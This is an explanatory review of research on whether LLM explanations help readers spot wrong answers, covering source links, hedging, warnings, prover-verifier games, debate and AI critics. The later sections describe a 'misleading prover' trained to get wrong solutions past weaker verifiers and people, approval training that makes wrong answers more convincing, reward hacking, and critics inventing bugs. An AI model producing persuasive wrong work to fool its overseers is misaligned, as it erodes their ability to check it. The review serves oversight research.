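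Lukassen and colleagues conclude that explanations raise confidence whatever they contain. Their evidence comes mostly from the second task, where average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one for another week. The first increase was significant (p = .002) and the second narrowly missed the usual cut-off (p = .051). In the first, third and fourth tasks, adding explanations had no significant effect on confidence. The irrelevant explanation raised confidence nearly as much as the relevant one in the second task, which gives their conclusion some support, but the effect was small and didn't appear consistently.

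The result was clearest in the fifth task, where the researchers replaced the household's recent electricity use with figures unlike any in the data. For example, the week before a winter forecast would show about 50 kWh, when an average week was about 177. Readers should have called these forecasts unreliable, but they accepted 70% of them without an explanation and 85% with one. With explanations, discrimination, the gap between the rates of correct and wrong acceptance, fell from 25 points to 13.

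The explanations described the absurd figures as if they made sense. They may also have told readers what to conclude, because the prompt asked for advice on how far to trust each forecast. In a sample explanation of an ordinary week, GPT-4o wrote that the reader could reasonably trust the forecast, give or take 25 kWh, but the forecast was off by 33 kWh.

The experiment is good evidence that an explanation of a highly rated kind can make a model worse at noticing bad inputs, but it did not test people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be misled even more, since fluent writing sways them. But people could also benefit more, because the explanations are meant for readers who can't interpret the SHAP numbers. The model readers already could, so the bullet points gave them little new information. Models and people have differed before, as when Hong and Roth found that explanations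 helped models predict GPT-4's answers much more than they helped people.

### Explanations for learners

Ai and colleagues did test people. They wanted to teach a strategy for finding the one broken gate in an electrical circuit, where a gate is a junction that passes power on. The learner supplies power at some point in the circuit and sees whether the bulb lights up, which narrows down where the fault can be. The best first test splits the suspect gates as evenly as possible. If p is the share of suspects in the smaller group, then:

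information from the test = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that splits them one and seven gives about 0.54 bits.

The LENS system first learns the strategy from example circuits and represents it as a computer program. Two LLMs specialised in code translate the program into plain English, and a third LLM combines their translations into an explanation. Three models then score the explanations against an expert's reference answer.

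The judges gave LENS higher scores than simpler ways of prompting an LLM. Short template-based explanations of a board game and a sorting method had helped people learn in earlier experiments, but the judges preferred LENS's explanations and found the template-based ones lacking in educational value. This comparison was somewhat unfair because the learners had seen the template-based explanations alongside pictures, while the judges seem to have received only placeholders for the pictures.

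Experts then read the top-scoring quarter of the circuit explanations and chose one for each of three lessons, putting correctness ahead of the score. They found serious mistakes in some high-scoring explanations. One, by DeepSeek-R1, told learners to count the gates before and after each test point, which doesn't work in circuits with branches. All three judges had access to a correct reference answer, but DeepSeek-R1 gave its own explanation 8 out of 10, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it 6 and o3-mini gave it 9. Ai and colleagues included o3-mini as a neutral judge because it hadn't written any of the explanations, so favouritism can't explain the highest score.

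For the trial, Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144. One group of 40 learned from practice problems with feedback. A second group of 62 also got the LENS explanations, and a third group of 42 got the experts' reference answers instead. The second and third groups also saw highlights on the circuit diagrams. Everyone then tried to pick the best first test in 15 new problems, five each about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. Their score depended on how much information their chosen test would give.

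The three groups did about equally well on all three kinds of problem (p = .32, .85 and .41). The LENS explanations scored highly and experts approved of them, but people who read them did no better than people who had only practised.

Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first trial. In this group, those who read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who had only practised (p = .046) and those who had read LENS explanations (p = .038). This is weak evidence that the experts' explanations were better, because the researchers hadn't planned the comparison and tried several other ways of dividing the participants.

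They suggest that the LENS explanations overwhelmed learners, and that the judges didn't penalise this enough. In the lesson on choosing a test, the expert took 38 words to tell learners to note the sizes of the two groups for each possible test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The LENS explanation took more than 300 words to give the same advice, and introduced an "Optimal Test Finder" and a "Group Size Calculator". The prompt had asked for new names like these.

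Another possible reason is that one of the chosen explanations seems to be wrong. In the second lesson, learners had to divide the gates into two groups for a test at point C. The expert's answer puts the gates whose power all flows to C in the first group. The LENS explanation reverses the direction and puts the gates that get all their power from C in that group. Ai and colleagues chose it as a correct account of the strategy. If they missed this error, the trial partly tested what people learn from a faulty explanation, and length alone can't explain the disappointing result.

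### Comparing scores with results

Both experiments show that a high score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. They don't show how well scores predict usefulness, because neither gave readers low-scoring explanations for comparison. Readers might have done even worse with those.

To find out, researchers would have to give explanations with a wide range of scores to different readers and see whether those who read the higher-scoring ones made better decisions. Chen and colleagues describe a similar comparison between rubric scores and conversion rates. Some criteria predicted conversion rates well and others hardly at all, and including the weak criteria made the total score less informative.

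A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it scores answers or compares them. In legal tasks that Chen and colleagues discuss, rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.91 when the judge chose the better of two answers. But a direct comparison still measures the quality of the text, not what someone does after reading it.

A score can reasonably establish things visible in the text, such as whether an explanation gives a reason, covers the points on a list or stays within a word limit. A judge with a reliable reference answer can also check whether the explanation agrees with it, though the scores of 8, 6 and 9 show that this check may fail. But whether "it had a thatched roof" helps Bob depends on what he already knows about thatch and whether he is choosing a new roof. The judge would need to know both, and would still only be predicting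 how he would choose.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* recommends using model judges to draw up a shortlist for people to evaluate. This saves a lot of work, but the shortlist will depend on what the judge scores highly. A judge that gives higher scores for depth and detail might well reject the expert's 38-word explanation before any learner could use it.

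## What can be added to an explanation so that readers notice errors?

Researchers have tried to help readers notice errors by adding links to sources, arguments against the answer, statements of doubt, warnings and forced delays. Some give readers new information, such as a web page that contradicts a wrong answer. Others only push readers to think harder about what they already have. Either kind can reduce overreliance, but so can anything that makes readers accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong.

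### Links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first asked 16 people to think aloud while each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases. In nine of them, the participant gave the same wrong answer, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7.

Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-ups, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say how confident it was. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, although their confidence rose more than twice as often as it fell. Checking sources seemed to work better. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and they had looked at sources in seven of those. One question was about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT assumed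 the wrong board size, and a participant who had first accepted its answer found the mistake after checking.

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Every question had two possible answers and came with a reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The reply contained an answer, either alone or with an explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves.

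| Shown with the answer | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 | 51.5% |

The gap is negative in the first two rows because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the difference between those two effects is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .002).

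Even when replies included links, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. Each of the 308 participants received four replies with links, but 189 never clicked one. When people clicked, they accepted 82% of the right answers and 63% of the wrong ones, compared with 75% and 76% when they didn't. They also spent about twice as long on a question when they clicked, 2.11 minutes instead of 1.08. The people who clicked may have been more careful or doubtful to begin with, so these figures probably overstate the effect of clicking.

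Some participants judged answers by whether they included links, without reading the links. They wrote that an answer with sources felt more credible, or that missing sources were a "red flag". When Theta was wrong, links also raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some of that increase was justified, because the average includes people who had opened a link and rejected Theta's answer.

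Adding an explanation undid much of the benefit of the links. People accepted wrong answers 68.2% of the time with links alone and 76.9% with links and an explanation. An explanation may make readers feel they have less to check, though the drop in clicking was small and could be chance. People also accepted more right answers when they had both. If these rates held for a more accurate model, people would judge more answers correctly with both than with links alone once the model was right more than about 57% of the time.

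### When the source does not support the claim

Kim and colleagues used links that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but chatbots' sources are not always so good. They cite an evaluation of AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, who found that the engines' replies often contained inaccurate citations and unsupported statements, and a case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references. Kim and colleagues did not test bad links but suspect that such links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

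Their data suggest this is because most participants never opened the links, so they saw the same thing whether or not the pages supported the answer. Readers who do click can easily notice a broken link. One participant in the think-aloud study lost confidence in an answer because some links didn't open or led to pages with nothing relevant.

An error is harder to notice when the explanation cites a relevant page that contradicts it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues gave ChatGPT paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked it to argue both for and against various claims. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. ChatGPT attributed this claim to Wikipedia when arguing for it, but used the same paragraphs to give the correct rank, fifth, when arguing against it. If a chatbot had produced only the first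 argument, with a working link to Torre's page, a reader would have had to find the ranking there and compare it with the claim to notice the error.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Readers can sometimes catch an error from the explanation alone, because it contradicts the answer. When Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the explanations for right answers did.

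People accepted wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, about 73% when there was no explanation, and 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions therefore cancelled out the extra persuasion that an explanation usually provides, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

This result rests on three questions, and the contradictions arose by accident, so people may have found those particular answers easier to doubt for other reasons. The experiment also can't show whether contradictions lead attentive readers to reject right answers, because no right answer came with a contradictory explanation. In practice, this could happen when a model answers correctly but makes a slip in its explanation.

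Si and colleagues also found that when people correctly overruled a wrong explanation, 41% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then confirmed both facts.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could look for contradictions in an explanation and highlight them, but they haven't tested this.

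### Arguments on both sides

A reader who gets only a defence of an answer has to think of the objections alone. Si and colleagues tried supplying the objections. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements based on Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other four groups also saw one of the following: ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation; its arguments for and against the claim; ten paragraphs from Wikipedia; or the paragraphs with the verdict and explanation.

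ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, and the table shows how often people's judgements matched that verdict. People who saw nothing, the two-sided arguments or the paragraphs alone didn't know the verdict, so their matching it only means that they reached the same conclusion.

| Shown with the claim | Matched ChatGPT when it was right | Matched ChatGPT when it was wrong | Gap (points) |
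|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 10 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 29 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 |

Compared with the one-sided explanation, arguments on both sides made people 21 percentage points more accurate when ChatGPT was wrong (p = .009) but 14 points less accurate when it was right (p = .008). Because ChatGPT was usually right, the figures imply lower overall accuracy with two-sided arguments (about 69% of claims judged correctly) than with one-sided explanations (74%) or the paragraphs (73%).

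The paragraphs had the widest gap, but with only 16 people in each group, their lead over the two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance. They also took the most effort, with people spending 2.5 minutes on each claim, compared with 1 minute with the one-sided explanation. People given both spent 2.7 minutes and did no better than those given only the paragraphs. When ChatGPT was wrong, they did somewhat worse, similar to what happened when Kim and colleagues put an explanation beside the links.

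People shown arguments for and against a claim most often chose the side that seemed stronger. This works only if the argument for the wrong side is weaker, as it often was in 2023. One true claim was that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by treating proposed missions as past visits and saying that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". About a quarter of the reasons people gave were that both sides had reached the same conclusion, which happened because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the side it was given. A current model would probably argue better for the wrong side, so readers could no longer rely on weak arguments or matching conclusions to find the right answer.

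Palod and colleagues later judged two-sided explanations much more favourably, but the two sets of results are similar. Replacing one-sided explanations with two-sided ones widened the gap by 7 points in the earlier experiment and 5 in the later one. In both, readers accepted fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

The experiments differed more in their conditions than in the explanations themselves. Palod and colleagues used answers that were wrong half the time, which rewards caution. At the acceptance rates Si and colleagues found, two-sided arguments would help readers more than one-sided ones only if the model were right less than 60% of the time. Si and colleagues also had a comparison group that could read Wikipedia, whereas nobody in the exam experiment could look anything up.

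Whether readers see the model's verdict may also matter. Palod and colleagues showed people the verdict and then the case for and against it. Si and colleagues had people pick a side without telling them which one ChatGPT favoured. Hiding the verdict prevents readers from simply following it, but also withholds a verdict that was right 78% of the time.

### Stated uncertainty

Models often have useful information about their own reliability that readers don't see. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it calculates a probability for each option, and developers can read these numbers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with the confidence people formed from the model's explanations. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. For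 trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a question with the model's explanation, asked them to estimate the chance that the model's answer was right, and then measured two gaps between the model and the participants.

The calibration gap is how much worse the readers' confidence matches the model's actual accuracy than the model's internal confidence does. To measure either one, the researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average these differences:

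calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

If a reader is about 90% sure of each of ten answers and six are right, that group has an error of 30 percentage points. Readers had much larger errors than the models did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the models' internal confidence and readers' confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, guessing would favor the right one 50% of the time. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, but readers' confidence was higher for it only 59–60% of the time. So the explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' internal probabilities.

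In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Wording that expressed more certainty made people much more confident.

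Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers were more confident in the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the nine-word replies. Both figures are close to chance partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong.

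Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching hedges to the model's internal confidence by analyzing only the ratings where the wording already happened to match. Both gaps narrowed. This is a simulation, because no group of readers saw only matched wording. Such readers might do better still, since they could learn that the hedges were informative.

Matching the wording did not improve the answers people chose on the multiple-choice questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. "I am not sure" is useful mainly to readers who can check another source, which these participants could not do.

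Asking a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors into its explanation. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to express doubt, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Most chatbot users can't see the model's internal probabilities and have to rely on what it writes. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking models for their confidence was less accurate than reading the probabilities. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier experiments found that some ways of expressing uncertainty in ordinary language helped people rely on LLMs appropriately and others did not.

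More recent models still have this problem. In the LSAT study by Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 often assigned near-certainty to its answer whether or not it was right, so its probabilities did little to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader can check whether a chatbot's hedges are informative by asking it questions with known answers and seeing whether it sounds less sure when it is wrong.

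### Warnings and pauses

Some designers try to change the reader's behaviour instead of the information in the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) uses a method from medicine, where checklists and time-outs make doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis. The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI, not an LLM, suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

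Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right one only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had to wait or take an extra step. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the delays and extra steps removed less than half of the harm.

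Across all meals, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time without the pauses and 57% with them. Since the pauses improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

The pauses made the system seem more complex, and people handled the AI's errors worst when using the designs they liked and trusted most. Participants who enjoy thinking hard also gained more on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%. Other participants' rate rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

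Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three additions to advice from GPT-4o:

- **Disclaimer:** a closing sentence that reminded people to verify the information.
- **Highlighting:** red or pink shading on words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Unstated answer:** an argument that supported an answer without naming it, so that people had to work it out.

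Each of the 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so even the comparison group had one of the pauses that Buçinca and colleagues tested. On the LSAT questions, the advice was wrong about half the time. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

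| LSAT advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With answer unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 |

All three additions made people less likely to follow wrong advice. With highlighting and unstated answers, people also seemed less likely to follow right advice, but those drops were not statistically significant. None of the additions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

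Highlighting low-probability words is a flawed guide to errors, because a word can have a low probability either when the model is uncertain about a fact or when the sentence could be phrased in several ways. If the model's probability is split between "large" and "big", the highlighting doesn't indicate whether the claim is true. Bo and colleagues didn't tell participants how they had chosen the highlighted words. Participants took longer to read the highlighted advice and found it less helpful than advice without highlighting.

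The disclaimer did best, which is surprising because it was identical on right and wrong advice. It could only have helped by making people check the argument more carefully, yet they spent little extra time on the argument. Bo and colleagues tested how well people chose when to follow advice, comparing three additions with plain advice on the LSAT and on three measures of the jar estimates. Of the 12 comparisons, only the disclaimer on the LSAT showed a significant improvement (p = .04), and one such result in 12 could easily be chance. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon alone made no difference, and trust fell only among people who used a tool to check the answer. Even if a disclaimer works at first, people may stop noticing it after seeing it on a hundred replies.

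In the jar task, no addition reliably improved people's choices. When the advice left out the answer, people had to finish the calculation themselves, which nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first estimate. Many ignored the advice instead. The share who moved their estimate at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%.

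People's confidence was also a poor sign of whether they had made a mistake. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they made the right choice (p = .02).

### Better discrimination or less acceptance

The experiments used different tasks and readers, so only rough comparisons between them are possible. The table shows how each addition changed the acceptance of right and wrong answers, in percentage points. The last column shows how accurate the model can be before the addition leads to fewer correct judgements overall, if readers' acceptance rates stay the same:

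break-even accuracy = fall in wrong acceptance ÷ (fall in wrong acceptance + fall in correct acceptance)

| Addition | Study | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Gap | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links beside a bare answer | Kim and colleagues | +6 | −10 | +16 | none |
| Links beside an explanation | Kim and colleagues | +2 | −6 | +8 | none |
| Two-sided instead of one-sided arguments | Si and colleagues | −14 | −21 | +7 | 60% |
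| Disclaimer (LSAT) | Bo and colleagues | +5 | −12 | +17 | none |
| Highlighting (LSAT) | Bo and colleagues | −14 | −18 | +4 | 56% |
| Unstated answer (LSAT) | Bo and colleagues | −8 | −19 | +11 | 70% |

Links have the best evidence of helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is plausible because a good source gives readers different information when the answer is wrong than when it is right. The disclaimer's figures look just as good but are much less certain. Hedges that match the model's internal confidence should also help, because they too differ between right and wrong answers. So far, this has been shown only by selecting from existing ratings.

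Highlighting and two-sided arguments mostly made readers less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Withholding the answer worked somewhat better on LSAT questions but not on the jars task. Buçinca and colleagues tested forced pauses with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and the gains and losses about cancelled out.

Many current models are right more often than that on ordinary questions, so general caution would make readers reject many right answers. Suppose a model is right 90 times in 100, and readers respond to two-sided arguments as they did in the experiment by Si and colleagues. They would accept about two fewer wrong answers than with one-sided explanations, but reject about 13 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This could easily be true of a question about combining two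 medicines, where a needless call to a pharmacist takes a few minutes, but it is rarely true of trivia.

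## Can models be trained to write explanations that readers can check?

Readers would have less need for links, hedges and warnings if explanations were easy to check. Developers could train models to write such explanations, but they would have to decide what to reward. Rewarding human approval is risky, since Wen and colleagues found that it can make wrong answers more convincing. Rewarding only right answers has a different problem.

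### Right answers that are hard to follow

A model rewarded only for its final answer gets the same reward for a confusing solution as for a clear one that reaches the same answer.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics problems. It got many more answers right, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. People made nearly twice as many errors with the highly trained model's solutions, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model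 often got wrong.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. OpenAI had used about a thousand times less computing power to pretrain the verifier. Each round has three stages:

1. The prover writes solutions to problems with known answers, and the verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
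2. A prompt gives the prover a helpful or a misleading role. The helpful role earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the misleading role for wrong solutions that it scores highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, and both models start again from their original state.

A trick that works on the verifier in one round should therefore fail in the next. Ideally, the helpful prover solves every problem in a way the verifier accepts, and no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted.

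The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other solutions to the same problem:

- **Above average, and suits the role:** plus the difference from the average.
- **Above average, but doesn't suit the role:** minus the difference.
- **Average or below:** −1.

In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The wrong solutions below come from OpenAI's misleading prover, but the scores are invented.

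| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward, helpful role | Reward, misleading role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear steps to 45 | 5 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15, so her father is 75 | 3.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| A page of muddle that ends in 45 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shawna is 9, and 5 × 9 = 36 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct but muddled answer earns even less reward than a convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect that answers in the two roles came to differ in style, so the verifier could learn to tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

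Seventy-five people judged the helpful prover's solutions, again with a 45-second limit and a balance of right and wrong solutions. They judged solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. By the final round, they did as well as they had with the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model.

The misleading prover's errors also became harder for people to spot. This result is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so they may have got tired or learned from practice. The result still points to a risk, since the helpful and misleading provers are the same model with different prompts.

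### What clarity costs

The helpful prover, whose explanations were clearer, achieved only half of the accuracy gain that came from training for right answers alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for right answers. The helpful prover thus makes 40 errors in 100 problems instead of 20, so readers would have to miss errors at half the rate to accept the same number of wrong answers.

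Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system. Their solver got 57.0% of school mathematics problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after a "translator" rewrote its solutions. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They used the small, old Llama 2 model and didn't test the solutions on people, though they noticed that the rewritten ones became shorter and better structured.

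A rewritten solution is a post-hoc explanation, but readers can still use it to check an answer. When the solver is wrong, the translator has to keep the wrong answer, and the rewrite helps readers only if it leaves the error visible.

Both versions of the game need problems with known answers, so they can't directly train a model to explain a lease. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes prover-verifier games as mainly a way to train models, so the user gets the solution but not the verifier. An exception is work by Amit and colleagues, in which a fixed verifier queries the model about each of its answers.

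### Debate

In a prover-verifier game, the judge sees one solution at a time. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks an answer. Debate should favour the truth if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with human judges. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judges couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote it, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong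 half the time.

The researchers recruited 30 people and kept the 21 who did best in a trial phase. These judges made 953 judgements in the final test. The table also shows the results for LLM judges.

| What the judge had | People's accuracy | LLM judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One model's case for an answer | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

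Khan and colleagues expected people who could read the story to score at least 89%, so debate was nearly as good as reading it. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference. When human judges went wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

With LLM judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive advisers arguing alone led to less accurate ones. This may explain why Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave a single LLM so little advantage in persuading someone. The advantage was smaller for LLMs than for human advisers, and they suggest that it may shrink further as models become more persuasive. Adding an opponent who can quote the evidence might reverse that trend.

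The verified quotations were essential because, as Khan and colleagues point out, without them a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right. The judges were also able to understand the text and lacked only access to it. Quotations from a textbook might not help someone who can't follow calculus.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had reported a similar benefit with human debaters, also using a text that the judges couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, with LLMs as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the single adviser had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. But that is a weak baseline, because a real chatbot doesn't defend a wrong answer half the time.

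### Debate without a hidden text

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried a more realistic comparison. They asked 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an LLM whose answers were right three times out of four. Half of the participants first read arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

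People who read the arguments got 73% right and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the model's 75%, so they would have done at least as well by copying it. The arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, according to an unplanned analysis, but people who read them were also worse calibrated.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In a group that heard from a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

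The rise looks large partly because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Final accuracy was 9 points higher with debate than with a single adviser, but the margin of error was about 15 points. Two more groups read debates before discussing them, and reading alone raised accuracy from 52% to 63% in one and from 50% to 54% in the other. Across all three groups, people were right about 59% of the time after a debate, up from 48%. So debate probably helps people judge unfamiliar facts, but these readers still chose the false statement about four times in ten.

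### Critics that point out flaws

Readers may need only a critic rather than a whole debate. A critic is a model that points out flaws in an answer, and the reader decides whether each criticism is right. In an early experiment, people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human feedback to train LLM critics to review code written by LLMs. People preferred the critics' reviews to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The critics also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

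But the critic models also invented bugs, which could lead a reader to reject a correct answer. People working with a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

Invented flaws matter more when the original answers are usually right. Suppose a critic finds a real flaw in 80% of wrong answers and invents one in 10% of right answers. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, it criticises 45, of which 40 are wrong. If only 10 are wrong, it criticises 17, of which 8 are wrong, so a reader who rejected every criticised answer would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

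Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on competitive programming problems and difficult visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic made the judge significantly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Judges in those pairings accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as they did without the critic, so the critic did more than make them cautious.

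In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise its criticisms without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a human reader who accepts criticisms without checking them could easily have the same problem. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first response, so longer exchanges may not be worth the extra reading.

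### Training a writer against a critic

A critic can also help to train the model that writes the solutions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this with problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school pupils. One Gemini model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them, while a weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the writer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

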